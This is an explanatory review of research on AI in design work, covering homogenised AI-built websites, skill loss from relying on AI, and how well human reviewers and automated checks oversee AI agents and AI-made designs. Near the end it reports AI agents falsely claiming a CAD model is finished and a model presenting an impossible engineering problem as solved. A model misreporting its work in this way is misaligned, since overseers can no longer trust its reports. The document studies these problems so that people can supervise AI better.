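The researchers analysed 73 promotional websites that graduate students built, each for a different business, such as a taco truck, a veterinary clinic or a school in India. The course recommended Lovable, a tool that turns plain-language requests into working websites, though students could use others. Part of the grade was for original design that avoided a generic AI look.

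The researchers had a computer vision model compare the homepages on a scale where 100 means identical. The average pair scored 22.8, but the typical site's closest match scored 49. The most similar pair, two IT consultancy sites by different students, scored 86. In one analysis, 64 of the 73 sites fell into six recurring styles, such as a banner above a grid of identical cards, though other reasonable settings gave from three to 12.

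Boussioux and colleagues say that 73 design problems produced roughly a dozen designs. This estimate is an "effective number", meaning the number of completely different designs that would give the same amount of variety. It was 12.0 for the websites and 21.6 for the kinds of business, but the two figures aren't comparable. The business figure treats a bakery and a restaurant as completely different, while the website figure falls whenever two designs partly resemble each other.

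More importantly, the study included no websites made without AI for comparison. Small-business homepages resemble one another anyway, and Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research showing that web design was already converging after 2007. The students also had the same teacher, examples and grading rules. Their sites may well be more alike than they would have been without AI, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

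### Did the builders defer?

This study also offers some evidence about deference, because nine students recorded themselves thinking aloud as they built their sites. They made 440 judgments of the AI's output, mostly about whether it worked or looked nice. Only 15 (3.4%) were about originality, even though originality counted towards the grade. In 14 of the 54 rounds of prompting (26%), the students said nothing about whether the result was good. They pointed out 92 faults, and for 37% of these they never said afterwards that the fault was fixed.

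Much of what the AI decided was not in the builders' instructions. In the eight rounds where the researchers could compare speech with typing, the builders voiced 38 wishes and typed 27 of them. The wishes they did not type included one for no AI-generated images. A builder who leaves such a choice open and then doesn't examine the result has deferred to the AI on it, perhaps without realising there was a choice.

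These figures are preliminary because an AI model labelled the recordings and people had not finished checking its labels. Silence is also ambiguous, because the builders talked less as their sessions went on and may have kept judging without saying so. Nine sessions are too few to test whether the builders who questioned the AI least made the most typical sites.

The students rated their control over the work at 67 out of 100 on average, but those who felt more in control didn't have detectably more original sites (a correlation of 0.06). Many wrote about how they had avoided a generic look, but without seeing everyone else's sites, they couldn't easily have known whether they had succeeded.

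*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses six website-building tools but does not report an experiment. Only Replit asked for more detail when a request was too short. The other five filled the gaps themselves. In one example, AI models gave a Japanese website a sparse, minimalist layout and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense pages. Someone who didn't know that could easily accept both the layout and the explanation.

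A typical design can be a good one. Boussioux and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer typical designs at first sight, but that unusual ones become more appealing with repeated exposure. When the students showed their sites to owners and customers, people asked for correct opening hours and working links, and nobody asked for a site that looked less like others. A dry cleaner may lose nothing by accepting the standard layout, but the same layout could be a poor choice for a design studio, and accepting it would then be over-reliance.

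### AI that widened the search

People also fixate without AI. Niwa and colleagues note that designers who adjust settings by hand often keep returning to the same few combinations. An AI's suggestions can move them away from these. In the drone experiment, the AI's suggestions differed more from the current drone than the students' own changes did. Students with AI submitted more distinct layouts, and their drones for the second and third objectives were less like the average drone in the study. But that average included drones made without AI, so the AI-assisted drones could still have resembled one another.

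In *FlexMind*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model tool of the same name with 20 professionals, half from engineering and half from design. The tool starts by offering 50 ideas in ten categories. The user picks one and can ask for its drawbacks, then for ways around each drawback, and so on along a branching tree. For example, one idea for washing clothes with less water is a lemon spray. One drawback is that it leaves some dirt behind, and one way around that is to shake the dirt loose with ultrasound.

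Each participant spent 30 minutes on one problem with FlexMind and 30 minutes on another with ChatGPT, both running the same model. Experts who didn't know which tool had produced an idea rated its novelty, feasibility and value. Ideas from FlexMind averaged 3.18 out of 5, against 2.59 for ChatGPT, and 17 of the 20 people did better with FlexMind. With FlexMind, they also developed their ideas further while exploring about as many themes (5.55 on average, against 5.95 with ChatGPT).

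FlexMind's better scores may come more from a larger choice of ideas than from deeper thinking about each one, although Yang and colleagues suggest that the tool worked partly by getting people to think ideas through. Participants saw more than three times as many solutions with FlexMind as with ChatGPT. They also asked for or looked up drawbacks far more often (5.60 times on average, against 0.50), but added about as many drawbacks of their own with either tool (1.50 and 1.65). Each further step in developing an idea went with a 0.59-point rise in quality with ChatGPT, but the same statistical model implies a rise of only about 0.16 with FlexMind.

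The experts may also have been rating some of the AI's own ideas, since participants could submit what the tool had written. If so, a person could have deferred to FlexMind and still submitted good work. The study had no group working without AI and didn't measure whether participants' ideas became more alike. It shows that the same language model can lead to better or worse ideas depending on how a tool presents its suggestions. In a follow-up with six senior practitioners, some used the tool's broader categories to get away from an idea they were stuck on.

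### What seems to make the difference

The timing of AI help may matter a great deal. According to a review of research on creative work cited by Boussioux and colleagues, AI help at the idea stage makes results more alike, but people who think of the ideas themselves and use AI to refine them largely avoid this. That fits the explanation of fixation, since these people form their own ideas before the AI's suggestions can crowd them out. An engineer could sketch a few brackets before opening the generative design tool, but may then find those sketches hard to give up, judging by the face-matching study.

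How finished the first suggestion looks could matter too. Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, argue that chatbots encourage fixation by producing a complete picture straight away. Their tool, HAICo, first shows a grid of rough ideas from distant subjects such as mythology and internet jokes, and makes a picture only after the user picks an idea or writes one. In a test with 24 people making posters, HAICo led to more novel and diverse images than ChatGPT did. But HAICo both delayed the picture and supplied unusual ideas, so either could have caused the difference. Most of the ideas also came from the AI, so the study didn't test whether it helps people to think of their own ideas first.

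Seeing drawbacks probably improves design quality, though the FlexMind evidence can't separate this effect from that of the number of ideas it offered. Someone who sees only a single bracket with its stress plot can accept or reject it, but someone who also sees that it will be hard to machine, and that a slightly heavier version won't be, can weigh the extra weight against easier machining. Niwa and colleagues' results show that such weighing can make a design worse by the stated goals, and it is most useful when those goals leave something out.

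De Freitas and colleagues report that asking for bolder and more distinct ideas makes a language model's output more diverse but has almost no effect on the diversity of people's ideas. They suggest having the model answer as various specific characters, such as a software engineer who collects stamps, to make different people's results less alike. If ten engineers each gave the AI a different starting point, they might no longer all see the same five brackets.

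They could also compare their designs with one another's, which would at least reveal the similarity that Boussioux and colleagues' students couldn't see. But seeing other people's designs also carries a risk of fixation. De Freitas and colleagues note that letting people see the leading entries in design contests raises average quality but lowers originality. One remedy they describe is to show AI-made variants of the best entries, which keep what makes a design work but change how it looks.

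## Does relying on AI weaken the ability to judge its work?

Accepting an AI's suggestions may weaken a designer's ability to judge them. An engineer who lets an AI work out every bracket gets less practice at seeing how loads travel through metal. That engineer may then be worse at spotting a fault in the AI's next bracket, and so more inclined to accept it without looking and learn even less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the worry to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

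This loop exists only if people who hand over their thinking learn less, people who have learned less are worse at judging the AI's work, and people who are worse at judging it defer to it more. There is good evidence that handing over the thinking can reduce learning, but much less evidence for the other two steps.

### Design students who used ChatGPT

In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026) studied 35 second-year user experience design students. As homework over two weeks, each student developed three concepts for an interactive shared space without generative AI, then three more with the free version of ChatGPT, which at the time ran GPT-3.5. After each set, the students rated statements about the work from 1 to 5.

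| Median rating | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in my design choices | 4 | 3 |
| Confident I came up with creative ideas | 4 | 3 |
| The process stimulated creative thinking | 4 | 3 |
| I felt in the flow | 4 | 3 |
| My energy was high | 3 | 2 |

All these drops were statistically significant, but the concepts were about as good. Two expert designers, who didn't know which concepts had involved ChatGPT, rated all 214 and found no significant difference in creativity (p = 0.676 for the students' average scores).

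The students also worked differently. Thirty asked ChatGPT for a detailed concept, often by giving it the brief, and they sketched less and made fewer collages. Eight reported copying its ideas with little change. In interviews, three students struggled to explain the purpose or details of concepts they had submitted, which would make those concepts hard for them to judge.

The students always used ChatGPT second, so they may simply have been tired or have used up their best ideas. Only 35 of the 96 students on the course completed all the research materials. The confidence question is also ambiguous, because a student who had pasted in ChatGPT's idea could truthfully say they hadn't come up with it.

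Krajcer and colleagues suggest a loop in which passive use of AI reduces a designer's sense of ownership, which lowers confidence and increases reliance on AI. They call the loop speculative, and some of their own evidence doesn't fit it. Four of the five students they interviewed were more confident in the ideas they had produced without ChatGPT, which is a reason to use it less.

The effect of relying on AI may depend on which tasks designers give it. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) surveyed students at the Politecnico di Milano and found that those who used AI to generate prototypes were more likely to feel a loss of creativity or ownership. Using it for research, writing or brainstorming was not significantly linked to these feelings.

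### Taking the AI away

People can feel less creative without being less skilled. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking don't establish that anyone's skill declined. To find out what people have learned, researchers have to test them without the AI.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it had already been given the solution to each problem, while others worked without AI. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems unaided.

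| Task | People analysed | Correct: had AI earlier | Correct: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between 10% and 7% (p = 0.239). The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could meet that cutoff by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test at the start, and the gap in correct answers was six points, down from 16.

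The skipping is harder to interpret. A post linked under Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) objects that participants earned about three dollars regardless of effort, so they had little reason to start thinking once the AI was removed. People who never had AI earned the same but skipped less, so pay alone can't explain the difference. The difference may still reflect brief irritation rather than a lasting loss of persistence, and nobody tested these people on a later day.

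*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger reversal in a 2025 trial of roughly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved students' mathematics practice by 48%, but those students did 17% worse than the comparison group on a later exam without it.

### Did the answers do the harm?

In the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI (77%).

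But users chose how to use the assistant, and the researchers relied on users' own reports of what they did. The more determined people may have been the ones who avoided asking for answers, since the 37 people who ignored the AI altogether solved 89% of the problems, well above the comparison group. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but its three easy problems were a poor measure of how hard people were willing to work.

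A chess experiment by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani gives better evidence because access to answers was randomly assigned. The researchers recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of training. According to the platform's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, and feedback after moving. Only one group could also click a button to reveal the best move.

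INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while those without the button improved by 64%. Asking for help reduced improvement when a position was difficult but within the player's reach, and made little difference when it was trivial or hopelessly hard. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers tested the players weeks later.

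Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. Some of the gap may therefore come from practising less. Glessmer notes that both groups still learned more than players who hadn't used the platform, but the researchers hadn't assigned those players at random.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), researchers also chose which of four assistants each of the 85 participants used to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. People whose assistant gave guided hints learned the most. Those with an ordinary chatbot learned the least but felt they understood the material well.

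### Some hints are worse than none

Hints don't always protect learning. In Wu, Yao and colleagues' *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (2026), 132 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for eight minutes, in one of three randomly assigned conditions for 20 minutes, and alone again for eight minutes. During the 20 minutes, one group had no AI. The other two groups could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI reveal the correct position of one object in one group, or three in the other.

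When people later worked alone, those who had been able to reveal one position with AI did somewhat worse than those who had no AI, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). Those who had been able to reveal three did about as well as those without AI. Wu and colleagues suspect that the smaller hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes the hint only repeated what a clue had stated.

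The larger hint widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. Among people who received it, the initially stronger half placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute in the final period, and the weaker half placed 2.63. Among people without AI, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. The weaker half had asked for help more often (on 37% of puzzles, against 22% for the stronger half) and had spent less of their time thinking alone.

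People chose how much to use the AI, so heavy use may not have caused the weak learning linked to it. The hints that gave one position and those that gave three differed in how much of the solution they revealed, but neither explained how to reason about the clues. In engineering, a good question about a bracket's load case might provide that kind of guidance.

### Learning enough to find a bug

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to design work. In it, 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an assistant running GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

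Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand (p = 0.010), according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Using AI saved about two minutes on average, though this difference could be due to chance.

This study comes closer than the fractions or chess studies to testing whether people can judge an AI's work, because its quiz included finding and explaining errors in code. The gap was widest on those questions, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learned to recognise them. But nobody had to decide whether to accept an AI's code, and the quiz came immediately after the task.

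How much the developers learned varied widely with how they used AI. Four had the AI write everything and pasted in the result, and they averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach.

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays that day, but their essays were no better when they wrote alone a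 week later.

The instructions may explain much of the difference between these two experiments. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn the topic and paid them partly for how well they did. An engineer rushing out a bracket before a deadline is more like the developers, and one with an afternoon to learn a new simulation program is more like the students.

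Most of these people were learning something new. The evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have is limited and mixed. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after working with AI. It describes the study as randomised, but the study's title calls it observational, so something other than AI may explain the decline. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, did better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant.

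### Does less skill lead to more deference?

Weaker puzzle solvers asked for more help. This fits a loop in which reliance weakens ability and weaker ability increases reliance, but these solvers were already weaker before they used the AI. In the truss experiment, students' ability made no detectable difference to how often they accepted suggestions.

The chess players asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the twelfth, even though their chess was improving, so declining skill can't explain their growing reliance. The platform matched opponents to each player's level, so tougher games may explain some of the rise, but habit and convenience seem likely causes too. Players told the researchers they knew the help button was bad for their learning. Both advanced players and beginners overused it.

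Liu and colleagues suggest how such a habit could reinforce itself. Once an AI has done a task in seconds, doing it unaided feels slower than it used to, which makes handing over the next task more attractive. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, an engineer could defer to AI more and more while still being able to judge a bracket.

Weaker judgment could lead people to rely on AI too little as well as too much, depending on how their confidence changes. The design students became less confident when using ChatGPT, and in the truss study low confidence was associated with accepting bad advice. But in the puzzle experiment, less able people who could reveal three positions were more convinced than the able ones that they had found a strategy (4.37 against 4.04 out of 5). People who overestimate their understanding may reject a good suggestion because it conflicts with a mistaken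 idea.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

If an AI reliably designs better brackets than engineers do, it may not matter much that an engineer can't design one unaided. The engineer could use the time spent preserving that skill to learn something the AI does badly.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses an economic model to analyse a researcher's choice between a short project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger, later reward. AI makes success more likely for someone with little skill, but prevents learning by doing. When quick rewards are tempting and resisting them takes effort, the availability of AI can harm even someone who never uses it. Without that temptation, they could ignore AI and be no worse off. The model also allows AI to increase the skill people acquire.

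The chess players seem to have had this problem with self-control. Of those with the button, 40% said they would choose training with no tips in future.

Some skills also matter because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can handle fractions, but students need to understand them before they can learn algebra. Calculating stresses by hand may be similar. An engineer may never need to do it at work, but doing it a few dozen times may be how engineers learn to recognise a stress that can't be right.

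It also matters how much of the job the AI does better than a person. A program that optimises perfectly for a reversed load case still produces the wrong bracket, so somebody has to be able to check what the program was asked to do. Shen and Tamkin list the coding skills that matter most for overseeing an AI, and most of those skills have a plausible equivalent in design.

| Coding skill | Likely equivalent in design | Needed to review AI work? |
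|---|---|---|
| Finding and diagnosing errors | Working out why a part fails a simulation | Yes |
| Reading code | Reading a drawing and its load case | Yes |
| Understanding the concepts | Knowing how forces pass through a part and why metal cracks | Yes |
| Remembering exact commands | Remembering CAD menus, or drawing every rounded edge by hand | Much less |

Reviewers also need to know where people will use the design. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), design students corrected AI output with knowledge they had gained from fieldwork. The need for human judgment may grow as AI improves. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), Choudhuri concludes from a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

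A manager may not notice when these skills are missing. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, Yao (2026) points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even if only one has learned anything. Contests that ban AI can help tell them apart.

No study of professional designers has tested whether letting an AI do the thinking makes them worse at judging its later suggestions. A company could test this by randomly assigning some engineers to attempt part of their work before consulting the AI and letting the others use it as they liked. After six months, both groups would review the same AI-designed brackets, some sound and some with hidden faults. One difficulty is that the AI would probably change during those six months. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that this was one reason her group studied chess.

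## Is a person who reviews AI-made designs a real check on them?

Engineers who keep their skills still have to use them when they review an AI-made design. In engineering, review means that a named person examines the work, can reject it, and is responsible if it fails.

To be a real check, the reviewer has to know enough to recognise a fault. An engineer who has never seen metal crack from vibration may not ask whether anyone checked the jet engine bracket for it. The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's assumptions, since a stress plot calculated with a load in the wrong direction will show the same safe green as a correct one. Gathering that evidence takes time. The reviewer also needs real authority to reject the design, which an engineer lacks if the manager has already promised the part to a customer.

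### What professional bodies ask of the person who signs

In the United States, an engineer who seals a design must have been in "responsible charge" of it, meaning direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Responsible Charge* excludes anyone who had no part in the design and reviewed the drawings only after others had prepared them.

AI tools can easily leave an engineer reviewing work they did not direct. An engineer who sets the load cases, rejects the first batch of brackets and changes the limits has directed the work, but one who only looks over a finished bracket from an AI agent has not, however carefully they look.

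The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, requires engineers to oversee all the data that goes into the AI and to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". In generative design, few engineers could meet the second requirement if "output" means the shape itself, because they would probably never have drawn the optimiser's shape unaided. Many could meet it if "output" means the evidence that the shape is strong enough, since they can recalculate the stresses.

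PEGNL licenses engineers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) lists over-reliance and automation bias among the risks that engineers must manage. Engineers can't use the software as a defence in disciplinary cases, and they could be disciplined for ignoring the guideline. They must verify AI-made designs independently, "using traditional methods or professional judgment". Allowing "professional judgment" alone weakens the rule, because an engineer could glance at the stress plot, find it plausible and call that professional judgment.

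Other guidance has less force. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes on a national statement that calls for independent checks of AI output, but notes that Idaho hasn't made the statement law. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer. That responsibility gives engineers a good reason to check a design, but they may still lack the time or test results to do it.

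### The EU's rule on automation bias

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to make it possible for people to oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

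Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since an engineer can know about the bias and still miss a reversed load. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Under the amendment, Article 14 won't apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

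Most design tools seem to fall outside the high-risk rules. AI connected with a regulated product is high-risk only if it is such a product itself or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a safety component as something that is part of the product, or meant to be. It counts AI that controls combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide, even if the AI's purpose is to save energy.

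An AI tool that an engineer uses to design an appliance's burner isn't part of the appliance that is sold. On this reading, the high-risk rules don't cover ordinary generative design tools, chat assistants that advise engineers, coding agents or website builders just because people design things with them. The amended Act also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control. The rules still cover a system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and someone could argue that this includes a tool that designs weak brackets. The guidelines are only a draft, so the boundary isn't fully settled. The finished product must still meet the safety law that applies to it, however it was designed.

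### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

The best records of people supervising an AI at work come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

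People who use automatic approval more also interrupt more, because someone who approves each step can object by refusing permission and has little need to interrupt. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, three of them bad. A new user who checks every step refuses three times, while an experienced user who lets the agent run interrupts it three times. Both have challenged the agent equally often, but the experienced user may have done so after the damage, which matters far more if the agent deleted a database than if it named a file badly.

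So the figures don't show whether experienced users supervised well or became careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may just be people changing the setting to what they prefer.

Approving every step can also become a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so good reviewers would also have approved most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People seem more willing to challenge an AI on a few decisions that shape the work than on a long series of small ones, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

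### How many faults do reviewers catch?

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command to see whether people were checking the requests. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each command blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught six that it allowed. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this check the default in place of manual approval, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

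The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The result also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and we can't tell how often the testers or the automated check would refuse a safe command.

People did about as badly in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), where 14 developers worked with AI coding assistants. Only two caught security faults that nobody had pointed out. One saw at once that the AI's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI about further security concerns and learned of a type of attack they hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or accepted code that was still insecure.

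People also miss flaws in work made without AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant wrote fully secure code, with or without GitHub Copilot, and most thought they had. On one task, three people without Copilot and one with it recognised that their code was insecure. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments.

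Reviewers seem to take AI-written code seriously. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from open-source projects and found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers examined the AI-generated code more closely, or that it needed more fixing.

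*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in quality between AI and human code by using only code that people had written. The researchers falsely labelled some passages as AI-generated and tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed the code. The label made reviewers look at a passage for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the code but deliberately didn't measure whether reviewers found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

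Better displays of an agent's work don't guarantee more accurate checking either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors when they read a log of an agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

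### What about AI-made parts?

There is much less evidence on engineers reviewing AI-made parts. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) examines "silent failures", in which an AI agent reports that it has finished a CAD model that is actually wrong. Its tests cover 13 tasks, with 122 checks on the models. The researchers have left the question of whether engineers would catch these failures for a follow-up study, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 13.6% for dangerous commands.

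*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice and concluded that AI can now build parts and assemblies and develop designs from functional requirements, but that professionals still have to verify the results. An AI's own report is a poor substitute for that check, because a model can recognise that a problem has no solution and still present it as solved (*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, 2026).

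A knowledgeable reviewer can catch many errors. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist worked with an AI on ideas for a particle detector. The physicist caught a result that was wrong by a factor of two, a circular argument about how to monitor one of the instruments, and several technologies that didn't suit their purpose. The pair worked best when the AI presented an analysis, the physicist challenged it and the AI revised it. But this is one expert's experience, and nobody can count the errors the physicist missed.

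### Reviewers who caught most of the AI's mistakes

A study of court paperwork had more hopeful results. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but its staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed such claims, some with an AI's recommendations and some without. For each requirement, the AI recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passages it relied on, which reviewers could open in the original file.

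Reviewers who used the AI overruled most of its mistakes. On average, they judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided reviewers and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The table shows how many of the defects in the claims each group caught, calculated from the reported rates.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is too old | 32 | 29 | 31 |
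| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **All** | **89** | **67 (75%)** | **75 (84%)** |

Most of these differences amount to one or two defects. Reviewers with the AI still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right, and they rejected some correct ones. They also turned down many sound claims. Of their rejections over the date of last payment, 43% were mistaken, compared with 59% among unaided reviewers.

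The students had nearly everything a reviewer needs: an 80-minute training session on recognizing defects, quotations that pointed to evidence in the original documents, a checklist, up to ten minutes per case and the power to reject. Court staff in Los Angeles, where the claims came from, average about four minutes per case and have no such standard checklist. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests on these grounds, although six had defects serious enough to block the judgment. Automation bias can't explain those misses, because the court wasn't using this AI.

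Court files are also easier to check than brackets. A reviewer can compare a date with its source document in seconds. The students did worst on the record of ownership, which took more reasoning. They caught only half of its six defects, with or without AI. Judging whether a load case describes the real forces on an engine is probably more like tracing ownership than looking up a date. The students' success is therefore a better reason to give reviewers training, sources and time than to expect engineers to catch 84% of faults.

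### What a reviewer's catch rate means for a design office

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 brackets and 5% of them are faulty. The numbers here are invented, and the reviewers approve every sound bracket.

| Faults caught | Faulty brackets stopped | Faulty brackets approved | Share of approved brackets that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 4.0% |

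Without review, 5% of the brackets would be faulty, so reviewers who catch 20% of faults barely improve on that. Yet the 40 faulty brackets they miss would have an engineer's approval, and a customer might trust them more because of it.

A better AI can lead reviewers to approve more faulty designs if they become less careful. Reviewers who catch 80% of faults would approve 10 faulty brackets in a batch of 1,000 that contains 50. If a better AI cut the number of faulty brackets to 20, but the reviewers had grown used to good ones and caught only 20% of faults, they would approve 16. Programmers become less vigilant over a long session, which suggests that this could happen, though nobody has shown it with brackets.

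A high rejection rate doesn't show that reviewers are doing a good job. If 50 of 1,000 AI-designed brackets are faulty, reviewers who catch 20% of the faulty ones and also reject 10% of the sound ones would send back 105 brackets, 95 of which were fine. They would look strict, but they would be relying too little on the AI's good work and missing most of its bad work.

### What different remedies ask of the reviewer

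Reviewers could run independent tests, record a judgment before they see the AI's, or face occasional planted errors.

| Remedy | What the reviewer must do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent simulation or test | Set it up from the original requirements and understand the result | Faults that the test doesn't cover |
| Own judgment first | Estimate the answer before opening the AI's design | Faults that the estimate doesn't touch |
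| Planted errors | Review as usual, without knowing which designs have been altered | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |

An independent test requires the least vigilance from a reviewer, because a computer measures the thousandth hole as accurately as the first. *Done Is Not Correct* proposes that CAD assistants not accept an agent's claim that it has finished until the agent has received measurements of its final model. The measurements come from the CAD program's geometry engine, not from the agent's account. But the paper warns that a part can pass every such check and still be impossible to manufacture or unfit for its purpose.

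A second simulation that reuses the AI's load case will repeat any error in those loads. To check them independently, the engineer has to go back to the requirements and enter the loads from scratch, which takes knowledge as well as time. A second AI may not have that knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs that broke a convention of some profession. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection rates for such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how many clues the code contained.

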